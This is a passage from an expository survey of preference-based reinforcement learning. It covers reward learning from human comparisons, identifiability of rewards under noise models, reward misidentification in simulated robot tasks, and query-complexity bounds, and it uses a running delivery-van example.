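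*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) is a current example of the loop, with a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the oracle. A simulated robot arm first explores without a task to collect varied images. In each later round, it attempts the task once, for at most 500 steps. The program draws three, four or five images at random from all those stored, and the oracle ranks them by how close the task is to completion. The paper compares applying the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings with splitting each ranking into pairs (ten for a ranking of five images) and applying the Bradley-Terry model.

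Their best Plackett-Luce setting reached a mean success rate of 86%, and in each of the three tasks at least one size of ranking did about as well as the other methods or better. This is encouraging, but picking the best of three sizes gives an advantage over a method that allows only one. The results also don't show whether the Plackett-Luce model is better than splitting rankings into pairs, since one or the other had the highest success rate in only two of the three tasks.

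### Learning without a reward model

Wirth and colleagues describe methods that learn a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model. Wilson and colleagues (2012), for example, assigned a probability to each possible policy and raised it when the policy's trajectories were closer to the preferred trajectory than to the rejected one. This requires a meaningful measure of the distance between two trajectories, which is hard to define for many tasks.

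Other methods learn a preference relation that predicts which of two actions is better in each state. The agent tries each action in a given state, follows its current policy from there, and asks the expert to compare the results. It uses the answers to train a classifier for each pair of actions. To choose an action in a new state, it combines the classifiers' predictions by voting.

Both approaches avoid the errors that a fitted reward can introduce, but a reward model is easier to reuse. Suppose the short cut deteriorates until it breaks six parcels in ten. A program that has fitted values of 2, 1 and 0 to the three endings only needs to update its count of breakages. The short cut is now worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the van should switch to the main road. A program that has learned only that the short cut is preferable to the main road has to ask the dispatcher again, because the dispatcher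 answered before the short cut deteriorated.

Kaufmann and colleagues add that researchers can test a reward model separately from the policy and fit it with ordinary supervised learning. They report that direct policy learning almost disappeared for a long time, until it attracted new interest as a way to fine-tune language models.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used the loop to train neural networks on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had attempted with human feedback. The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and seven Atari games. These tasks already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it had learned.

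They removed other clues to the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black area, and they stopped robot episodes from ending when the robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling was bad. They also dropped the original reward's penalty for using too much force at the robots' joints, which a person watching a video could not see.

Contractors read a description of each task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The agent received 700 human labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Labeling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The 5,500 pairs of Atari clips contain about 275,000 steps, roughly half a percent of the 50 million steps in a training run.

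The program fitted three reward models to different random samples of the labels and averaged their predictions. It asked mostly about pairs of clips on which the three models disagreed. The researchers also modified the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Without this change, the model would assign almost no probability to a mistake about two very different clips, even though a tired person can press the wrong key on any pair.

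For comparison, the researchers trained agents on the true reward, and on labels from a synthetic oracle, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although their results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the fitted reward favours behaviour that usually leads to success, which gives the agent guidance earlier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

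The Atari results were more mixed. An agent trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to one trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, and approached its level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but never caught up. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. They failed in Qbert, where the agent never completed the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, however, human labels led to better play than the true reward with the same type of algorithm. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns reward, but the contractors gave it credit for getting closer.

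The researchers then taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. With 900 labels, given in less than an hour, the one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. These tasks are closest to the method's purpose, but the evidence for them is the weakest, because the researchers gave the labels themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

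They also tested changes to parts of the method. Comparing single frames instead of clips made each label much less useful on the robotics tasks. Fitting the reward model to exact scores for each clip, which contain more information than comparisons, gave much worse results on those tasks, probably because the sizes of the scores varied widely. In the Atari games, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better. Asking about pairs on which the reward models disagreed sometimes worked worse than asking about random pairs.

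Collecting all the labels at the start of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies. The early labels described only a beginner's play, and the reward model fitted to them captured only part of the game.

The human results warrant caution. Each comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight robotics tasks. The contractors also had detailed instructions. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right and to break ties by its height. The benchmark experiments therefore show that labels can communicate a goal that someone has already put into words, but they are weaker evidence that the method can discover what a labeller wants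 when nobody has written it down.

The method also depends on the agent producing clips that differ in quality. In some games, an agent that explores at random makes so little progress that every clip looks equally bad. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) dealt with this by first training the agent to imitate an expert, then using comparisons to improve on the imitation. The agent could then learn games that require long exploration, including Montezuma's Revenge.

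## How much of the hidden reward can labels reveal?

If the dispatcher prefers A to B and B to C, the labels fit returns of 2, 1 and 0, but they also fit returns of 2, 1.5 and 0. With the first set, the risky route earns 1.2 on average and the safe route earns 1, so the van should take the risky route. With the second, the safe route earns 1.5 and the risky route still earns 1.2, so the van should stay on the main road. If the dispatcher never makes a mistake, repeating the same questions will not distinguish the two sets, because both predict the same answers.

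A reward is identifiable from a kind of label if only one reward function fits an unlimited number of those labels. If several fit, the reward is only partially identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain possible under various kinds of label, and whether the remaining uncertainty matters. It often doesn't. For example, returns of 4, 2 and 0 fit the dispatcher's labels as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, and both favour the same route. To choose a route, the program only needs to know where B lies between C and A. Because the short cut ends in A 60% of the time, the safe route is better when B is more than 60% of the way from C to A.

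### Reading sizes from mistakes

A dispatcher who follows the Bradley-Terry model makes more mistakes when two returns are close, so the frequency of mistakes is evidence about the size of the gap between the returns.

| Returns of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Risky |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 62% | 82% | 88% | Safe |

The program recovers a gap by inverting the logistic function. If the dispatcher prefers one ending to another with frequency p, and β = 1, the gap in return is log(p / (1 − p)). A frequency of 73% gives log(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99, while 62% gives 0.49 and 82% gives 1.52. These match the true gaps of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, apart from rounding. Comparing A with C would not distinguish the two cases, because the gap is 2 in both.

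But the frequencies have to be accurate. Suppose the true returns are 2, 1 and 0 and the dispatcher labels each pair 100 times. The fitted returns will favour the wrong route about one time in ten by chance. With 1,000 labels per pair, this almost never happens.

Large gaps are also hard to measure. A Bradley-Terry oracle makes about one mistake in 22,000 labels when the gap is 10, and one in 60,000 when it is 11. Few projects could collect enough labels to tell the two gaps apart.

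### Two cases where the best policy is out of reach

Wang and colleagues prove two results, their Lemmas 2 and 3, that show how much this recovery depends on the link function.

Lemma 3 covers an oracle that never errs. Suppose it always prefers ending A to B and B to C. One action always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. If the returns of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −1, the second action averages −0.25, so the first is better. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, the second action averages 0.25 and is better. Both sets of returns fit every label, so the labels can't determine the best policy. The same problem can arise wherever the link function is flat, because a larger gap between returns then has no effect on the labels.

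Lemma 2 covers an oracle that does err, but whose link function the agent does not know. Suppose it prefers the first ending to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic function explains these frequencies with returns of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link function made of straight lines, which rises less steeply once the gap exceeds 0.3, explains them with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The middle ending is 62% of the way up in the first case and 60% in the second. A gamble with a 61% chance of the first ending and a 39% chance of the third is therefore worse than the middle ending in one case and better in the other. (The paper prints these two chances the wrong way round, which would make the middle ending better in both cases.)

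The wrong choice in this example loses only about 1% of the difference between the best and worst endings. The example therefore proves that the agent can't identify the best policy, but not that the agent will do badly. Other frequencies do identify the best policy. If the dispatcher prefers A to B exactly as often as B to C, the two gaps must be equal under any strictly increasing link function. Frequencies of 73% and 73% therefore put B midway between A and C, and the risky route is best under all of these link functions.

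### When error-free labels are enough

For a fixed set of queries and an unlimited number of labels, an oracle that makes errors can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments leave strictly less uncertainty about the reward than error-free comparisons of the same segments. But the advantage depends on which queries the agent can make.

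Suppose the dispatcher can compare whole weeks of five deliveries, and the return of a week is the sum of the rewards for its deliveries. The program presents a week of five slow deliveries and a week with three fast deliveries and two broken parcels. The first week has a return of 5 if B is worth 1, or 7.5 if B is worth 1.5, and the second has a return of 6. Five trips on the short cut produce three fast deliveries and two broken parcels on average, so one error-free label is enough to choose the route.

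This query would also help with a noisy dispatcher. If B is worth 1, a Bradley-Terry dispatcher would answer it correctly 73% of the time, and the majority of 25 labels would be right more than 99% of the time. The 300 labels about single deliveries favoured the wrong route one time in ten, so choosing a good question matters more here than the noise.

Skalse and colleagues use a similar argument in an MDP with one state and two actions, where the first action has a reward of 1 and the second 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once. If an error-free oracle reports this tie, it reveals the ratio of the two rewards, and only their overall scale remains unknown. With single deliveries, by contrast, the labels reveal only the order of the returns.

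*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to infinitely long trajectories. When γ = 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. By choosing which steps contain a good transition and which a bad one, we can give the good transition any share of the total weight, much as a string of zeros and ones can express any fraction in binary. The trajectory then has the same return as a gamble between the two transitions repeated forever. The paper shows that error-free comparisons can in this way reveal sizes as well as order whenever γ is at least 0.5. But the result requires comparisons of every sequence of transitions, including those the environment could never produce.

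The program could also ask the dispatcher directly whether they prefer a slow delivery for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of a fast delivery and a 40% chance of a broken parcel. The program can then choose the route from the answer. By changing the odds until the dispatcher is indifferent, it can also find B's exact position, which is 75% of the way up if B is worth 1.5. This is the classical method of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and it works only if the dispatcher judges gambles by their expected return.

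When labels are limited, noise is mostly a disadvantage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a scaling law on 300,000 labels, of which Bradley-Terry noise had changed 33.6%. The law kept the same shape as with error-free labels, but the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts that shape for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, and the researchers suspect the extra comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

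### When the noise model is wrong

The oracle's mistakes can reveal the size of a reward gap only if their frequency depends on that size. Suppose the dispatcher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on every pair, however large the gap. The labels then favour A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each. These frequencies contain no information about the sizes of the gaps, but a program that assumes the Bradley-Terry model will still estimate sizes from them.

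Let g be the fitted gap between A and B. By symmetry, the gap between B and C is also g, and the gap between A and C is 2g. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit satisfies

σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.9 + 0.9,

where σ is the logistic function. The solution is g ≈ 1.63, so the fitted returns are about 3.27, 1.63 and 0. B is midway between A and C, and the program chooses the risky route, which it expects to earn 1.96 instead of 1.63. If B is really worth 1.5, each trip loses 0.3 on average compared with the safe route. More labels make the estimate more precise without moving it any closer to the truth.

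The labels could show that the fitted model is wrong. It predicts frequencies of 84% for the neighbouring endings and 96% for A over C, whereas the dispatcher's labels show 90% for all three pairs. With several hundred labels per pair, this mismatch would be hard to attribute to chance. But adding random errors to the Bradley-Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues did, would not correct the route. The two neighbouring pairs have equal frequencies, so the fitted gaps would still be equal. Under the correct noise model, the labels reveal only the order of the endings, so the program would have to ask a different question.

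Errors may also vary from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a labeller whose answer depends on the gap in reward, on how much attention the labeller gives to that pair, and on a default tendency towards one of the answers. For a pair i and j, with rewards vᵢ and vⱼ, the model can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (vᵢ − vⱼ) + η,

where p is the frequency with which the labeller prefers i, β measures attention and η is the default. Both can differ for every pair. The paper proves that any set of rewards can then fit any set of frequencies, because the defaults can absorb whatever is left over.

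Ruling out defaults helps only a little. Suppose the dispatcher gives half the usual attention to comparing A with B, and one and a half times the usual attention to comparing a broken parcel with a slow one. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 would then produce frequencies of 62%, 82% and 88%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these frequencies would give returns of 2, 1.5 and 0, which would send the van down the wrong route. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model can fix this. Separating attention from reward requires other evidence or a justified assumption.

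One alternative is to ask labellers directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labellers said how much they would pay to get one answer instead of the other, which reportedly took 6–10% longer per sample. More of the amounts were close to the centre, and fewer were extreme, than the Bradley-Terry model implies. Combining amounts from several people is difficult, however, because one person's amounts may not be on the same scale as another's.

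### What stays undetermined, and when it matters

Even with a correct noise model and unlimited labels, some features of the reward remain unknown. One is a constant added to the return of every trajectory. Adding 5, for example, changes neither the labels nor the best policy.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can do more harm, because it changes the return of a long trajectory more than that of a short one. Suppose each minute of driving has a reward of −1, so a direct trip of 10 minutes has a return of −10 and a detour of 20 minutes has a return of −20. Adding 2 to each minute's reward changes the returns to 10 and 20, so the detour becomes the better trip. If the dispatcher compares only clips of equal length, no label can reveal this error. The error does no harm if all episodes have the same length, but a program that controls when an episode ends may learn to drag it out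 or cut it short. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what labels reveal when segments have a minimum or maximum length.

The scale of the reward can also remain unknown. Error-free labels never reveal it, and Bradley-Terry labels reveal it only if β is known, because doubling every return changes the label probabilities in the same way as doubling β. The unknown scale does not affect the best policy unless the program has to combine the fitted reward with another quantity, such as a toll. In the original delivery problem, the short cut is better by 0.2. If it had a toll that the firm counted as a loss of 0.3, the van should take the main road. A program whose fitted returns were twice as large would estimate the short cut's advantage as 0.4 and choose to pay the toll.

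Potential shaping is a change to the rewards of single steps that cancels out over a whole trajectory. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where an episode ends. It then replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, a van earns a reward of 0 for driving from the depot to a bridge and 2 for driving from the bridge to the customer. With γ = 1, giving the bridge a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0 changes the rewards to 5 and −3, which still add up to 2. No comparison of complete trips can distinguish these rewards from the originals. A comparison of segments can, because a segment that ends at the bridge now has a return of 5 instead of 0. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so this uncertainty is harmless if the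 only aim is to find the best policy.

The table lists what Skalse and colleagues found for an unlimited number of labels, with β known for the Bradley-Terry comparisons. "Shaping" means potential shaping that gives every possible starting state the same potential.

| What the agent learns | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every complete trajectory | Shaping, with a potential of zero at the start |
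| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of all segments | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least shaping and scale |
| Error-free comparisons of all segments | At least scale, and at most any change that keeps zero rewards at zero and single-step rewards in order |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | Shaping and scale |

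"Nothing" in the third row is less realistic than it looks, because the proof compares a single step with a segment of no steps, whose return is zero. A dispatcher would have to answer the strange question of whether driving down a street is better than nothing happening. The rewards of transitions that never occur also remain unknown in every row.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects these results by showing that multiplying all returns by a positive number and adding a constant is equivalent to rescaling the rewards and applying potential shaping. Comparisons of gambles therefore determine everything about the return except its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

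The remaining uncertainty matters more if the environment changes. Suppose a program has learned only that the short cut is worth 1.2 on average. This fits returns of 2 for a fast delivery and 0 for a broken parcel, but it also fits returns of 0 for a fast delivery and 3 for a broken parcel. If the road deteriorates and six parcels in ten break, the short cut is worth 0.8 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data reveal only the average reward of each action, the reward learned in one environment can be almost anything in another where the actions have different consequences. Demonstrations have this weakness, but labels about endings avoid it because they distinguish a fast delivery from a broken parcel. These labels still give no information about an ending that never occurred in the old environment, such as a stolen parcel.

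Using several environments from the start can help identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that when an agent's choices are partly random, its demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

Labels may also fail to cover the choices that matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry comparisons identify differences in reward only where there are comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), if labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Similarly, if a dispatcher compared parcels only with parcels and frozen food only with frozen food, the program could add any constant to the rewards of all the food deliveries without contradicting a label. The labels would then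 not determine whether to deliver a parcel or frozen food when there is time for only one.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

In practice, a neural network fills such gaps by generalising from features of the trajectories, such as speeds and distances. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail badly, using three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

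Each task had a true reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of trajectories automatically. The trajectories came from an expert policy with different amounts of random disturbance. The researchers trained the reward model on 52,326 labelled pairs and tested it on pairs from other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results of three runs.

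| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad policy than to the good one (277 against 124 in the feeding task). The reinforcement learning algorithm had successfully maximised the learned reward, so the error was in the reward itself.

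In most of the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face. Past the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In Reacher, high speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin far faster than in any training trajectory.

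The evidence was probably narrower than it looks from the number of labels. Exactly 52,326 pairs can be formed from 324 trajectories, which suggests that the labels covered only a few hundred different attempts at each task. More comparisons among the same attempts would not show the model what happens behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This greatly improved the results in Reacher but did not help in feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the model needed. When the model could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the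 missing information was essential for learning the goal but not for carrying out the task.

When the researchers added noise to the labels, the policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. They tried four kinds of noise, including Bradley-Terry noise and flipping 10% of the labels at random. With Bradley-Terry noise, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, yet the policy was far worse. In theory, this kind of noise reveals the sizes of rewards, but the theory assumes that the program sees every pair often enough to know exactly how often each option is preferred. That is very different from fitting a neural network to a limited set of trajectories.

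High accuracy on similar pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to maximise. In one comparison, a model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data. A better test is to train a policy on the learned reward and look at what it does. An important limit of the experiments is that the labels were collected in advance. If the oracle had labelled the agent's new behaviour during training, a few labels might have corrected the spinning arm. Tien and colleagues explored this only briefly. They also tried penalising the policy for departing from the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

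*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) proposes asking labellers for a reason. In its example, a robot must pick up a box large enough to hold toys, and every query shows a large red box and a small blue one. The labeller always prefers the large box, but a reward model that prefers red also fits the labels perfectly. A short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", resolves the ambiguity. The method splits the model's description of a trajectory into the part that matches the reason and the rest, then trains the model to explain the preference by the matching part. When test conditions changed, for example when the colours were swapped, the reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would also separate size from colour, but someone would first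 have to notice that the large box was always red.

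## Is learning from labels harder than learning from rewards?

Suppose the van's program has to confirm that the short cut is better than the main road. If it sees the returns, about a hundred risky trips are enough, because they average about 1.2 and a safe trip always returns 1. If it sees only labels, it can ask the dispatcher to compare one risky trip with one safe trip at a time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the dispatcher prefers the risky trip in 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 55%, of these comparisons. The program needs nearly 500 comparisons to distinguish 55% from 50% with the same confidence.

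Labels give neither a reward for each step nor a total for the episode. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a case between per-step rewards and labels, in which the agent receives one number at the end of each episode. It treats preference-based learning as an extension of this case, with weaker feedback.

Simulating a trip is far easier than getting an answer from the dispatcher, so theorists count an agent's interactions with the environment (sample complexity) separately from its requests for labels (query complexity). In theory, an agent that learns from labels may need no more interactions than one that sees rewards, but it can also need an enormous number of queries.

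### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues prove this by placing a program, the Preference-to-Reward interface, between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the oracle. The algorithm submits a trajectory and gets back a number, just as it would in a standard MDP. The interface works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. It also runs a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory, τ₀.
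2. When the algorithm submits a trajectory τ, the interface calculates how far above or below τ₀ each candidate places it.
3. If the candidates agree to within a small tolerance, the interface returns one of their values and asks nothing.
4. If they disagree, it asks the oracle to compare τ with τ₀ m times. It then finds the difference in return that would produce the observed frequency under the link function, and returns that difference.
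5. It discards the candidates that fit the measured differences badly.

Suppose the van's program has three candidates. All of them give A a return of 2 and C a return of 0, but they give B a return of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The reference trip ended in B. The first risky trip ends in A, and the candidates disagree on whether A is 1.5, 1 or 0.5 above the reference, so the interface asks the dispatcher. The dispatcher prefers A about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1, so only the middle candidate remains. The interface then needs no more questions. When a later trip ends in C, it returns −1, and the algorithm can average the numbers as usual. The short cut averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, compared with 0 for the main road.

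A simpler approach is to ask about every trajectory, but then the number of questions grows with the number of trajectories, and training has to stop for each answer. Another is to fit a complete reward model before training. This requires trajectories from all over the environment, and Wang and colleagues point out that collecting them is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. With the interface, the learning algorithm explores, and the oracle only has to judge the trajectories the algorithm collects.

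The main theorem applies to any learning algorithm that still works when its rewards are slightly wrong, by up to some amount g. With high probability, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from the same number of interactions as it would need with rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries is at most

d² / (α² × g²),

where d measures how complex the set of candidates is and α is the smallest slope of the link function. Roughly speaking, d is the number of times a new trajectory can surprise a program that has fitted all the earlier ones. The number of interactions does not appear in the formula, so a longer training run does not by itself require more labels.

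For a tabular MDP, which has a finite list of |S| states and |A| actions, d is about |S||A|. An error of ε/H in each reward is tolerable, because H such errors add up to at most ε. The theorem then gives

- about H³|S||A| / ε² episodes, the same as with rewards
- about H²|S|²|A|² / (α²ε²) queries.

These figures are for an oracle that compares single actions in single states. For example, take 20 states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be 1, a tenth of the highest possible return. The formulas then give 40,000 episodes and, with 1/α² = 26, about 4 million queries. Constants and logarithms would change both numbers, but the bound allows far more queries than episodes.

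Part of this seems to come from the theorem's generality. There are only 40 state-action pairs here, and measuring each separately to within ε/H would take about H²/(α²ε²) labels per pair. That would remove one factor of |S||A| and reduce the total to about 100,000.

For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with a different algorithm that can learn from a single number per episode. They then bound the number of queries by about d³/(α²ε²).

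The theorem also assumes that the m answers to a repeated question are independent. This is doubtful for a person, who will probably remember the last answer and repeat it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. In theory, a ranking of K trajectories can replace up to about K comparisons, but in the proof the oracle ranks many copies of the same two trajectories. They think a person is unlikely to judge each copy afresh.

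### Why the range of returns matters

The slope of the link function determines how much the preference probability p changes when the gap in return changes. For the logistic function with β = 1, the slope is p(1 − p), which is largest when the two returns are equal and close to zero when they are far apart.

| Largest difference in return | Probability of preferring the better one | Smallest slope, α | 1/α² |
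|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 5 × 10⁸ |

If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the rewards for two steps differ by at most 1, but the total rewards for two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10. When the oracle compares whole trajectories, the bound on queries therefore grows exponentially with episode length.

A more accurate oracle can also make the bound worse, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that reveal how large the differences are. When the largest difference is 1, raising β to 3 increases 1/α² from 26 to 54.

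The number of labels needed is probably lower than the bound suggests. The factor 1/α² would be right if labels were equally noisy everywhere, but they are less noisy where the logistic function is flat, because nearly all of them are the same. A direct calculation gives a number of labels proportional to 1/α, which still grows exponentially with the gap and is about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Measuring that gap to within about 0.5 would take roughly 88,000 labels.

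The program would need far fewer labels if it avoided comparing such different trajectories. If the agent has also produced trajectories with returns of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program can measure ten gaps of 1 and add them up, which takes about 2,000 labels for the same accuracy. A guarantee based on this method could avoid the exponential factor, but it would have to assume that the agent can find the intermediate trajectories. The interface can't use this method because it compares everything with a single reference produced by a random policy. As the agent improves, its trajectories differ more from that reference and the labels become less informative.

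A recent guarantee for continuous problems still depends on the slope. A tabular bound doesn't help when the state includes a position or a speed, because there are infinitely many states. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) instead assumes that rewards and transitions vary smoothly. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, makes this assumption precise and lets the agent learn about one state from its experience in similar ones. In each of K rounds, the agent runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one Bradley-Terry label.

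Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the total regret grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per round tends to zero. They describe this as the first such result for preferences that covers the whole Matérn family, a widely used set of kernels for functions of different smoothness. The bound includes a factor of 1/α, where α is the smallest slope between −H and H. For episodes of ten steps, 1/α is again about 22,000.

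The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. It depends on a parameter that is always greater than 1 and is larger for smoother functions. When the parameter is 2, the bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many rounds. For extremely smooth functions, halving it takes only four times as many. The algorithm may do better than its bound, and whether a better bound is possible is an open question. In this setting, the agent can't reduce the number of labels it needs by driving more, because every pair of episodes comes with one label.

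### Learning by comparing actions

An agent can also learn without any numerical rewards for the task. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave what they believe is the first preference-based algorithm with a bound on the steps and comparisons it needs to reach a given accuracy. Earlier theory guaranteed only that an agent would improve in the long run.

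The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. In each state at the last step, it treats the actions as the options of a dueling bandit and finds the best one by comparison. It then moves back one step. To compare two actions there, it takes each in turn, follows the policy it has already found for the remaining steps, and asks the oracle which result is better. With a simulator, the agent can start in any state. Without one, it has to reach the chosen state first, so the algorithm assigns an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise it.

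Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm needs about H²|S||A|/ε² comparisons with or without a simulator. At least |S||A|/ε² are unavoidable, so this is within a factor of about H² of the best possible. The number of steps is about H³|S||A|/ε² with a simulator, and H³|S|²|A|/ε³ + H³|S|⁴|A|/ε without one. Here, unlike with the interface, learning from labels costs the agent extra interactions as well. (The ε in these formulas is not directly comparable to the earlier one, because Xu and colleagues scale the rewards so that the best return is at most 1.)

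The result assumes that if one policy has a higher expected return than another, its trajectories beat the other's with probability at least 1/2 plus C₀ times the difference in expected return. The constant C₀ plays a similar role to α, and the number of comparisons needed grows as C₀ shrinks.

The assumption can fail even when the oracle makes no errors. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, and another that always returns 0.01. The first has ten times the average return, but an error-free oracle prefers it only 10% of the time. The same problem arises in the van example if a slow delivery is worth 1.5. An error-free dispatcher then prefers the risky trip 60% of the time, although it earns 0.3 less on average, so the algorithm would choose the wrong route.

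### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline setting, the agent receives a set of trajectories and labels and can neither act nor ask for more labels. Wang and colleagues cite work on this case by two groups, Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues (both 2023). This work assumes that the dataset has good coverage, meaning that it contains enough evidence about the trajectories a good policy would produce. If the firm's records contain only trips on the main road, no algorithm can learn from them that the short cut is better.

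Theorists usually combine coverage with pessimism, which means rating each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Pessimism is safer offline because the agent never finds out that it was wrong. An agent that can still explore benefits from optimism, because trying a route that might be excellent brings either a good return or useful information. Since labels only provide information about differences, the program rates each policy relative to a reference, such as always taking the main road.

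For example, suppose B is known to be worth 1 more than C, but the program has only four labels comparing A with B, all favouring A. The best fit makes A better than B by an unlimited amount, so the short cut looks far better than the main road. But four such labels would occur 5% of the time even if the dispatcher preferred A only 47% of the time, which would make A slightly worse than B. With C at 0, the short cut would then be worth about 0.54, so a pessimistic program keeps the van on the main road. With 200 labels, 146 of them favouring A, the same calculation would put the short cut's value at 1.05 or more, and the program would take it. Under pessimism, the van loses some return while data are scarce but is protected against lucky labels.

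An experiment in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the dataset's coverage matters. The method first uses unlabelled trajectories to learn where each action leads in the long run, then uses labels to find the preferred behaviour. In tasks that involved moving a point to a particular corner of a square, with 2,000 labelled pairs per task, it scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset's uneven coverage of the corners and to the limited information in short segments. In a related test, five methods that received true rewards also did poorly in the bottom right corner, with a best score of 236.

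### Choosing which questions to ask

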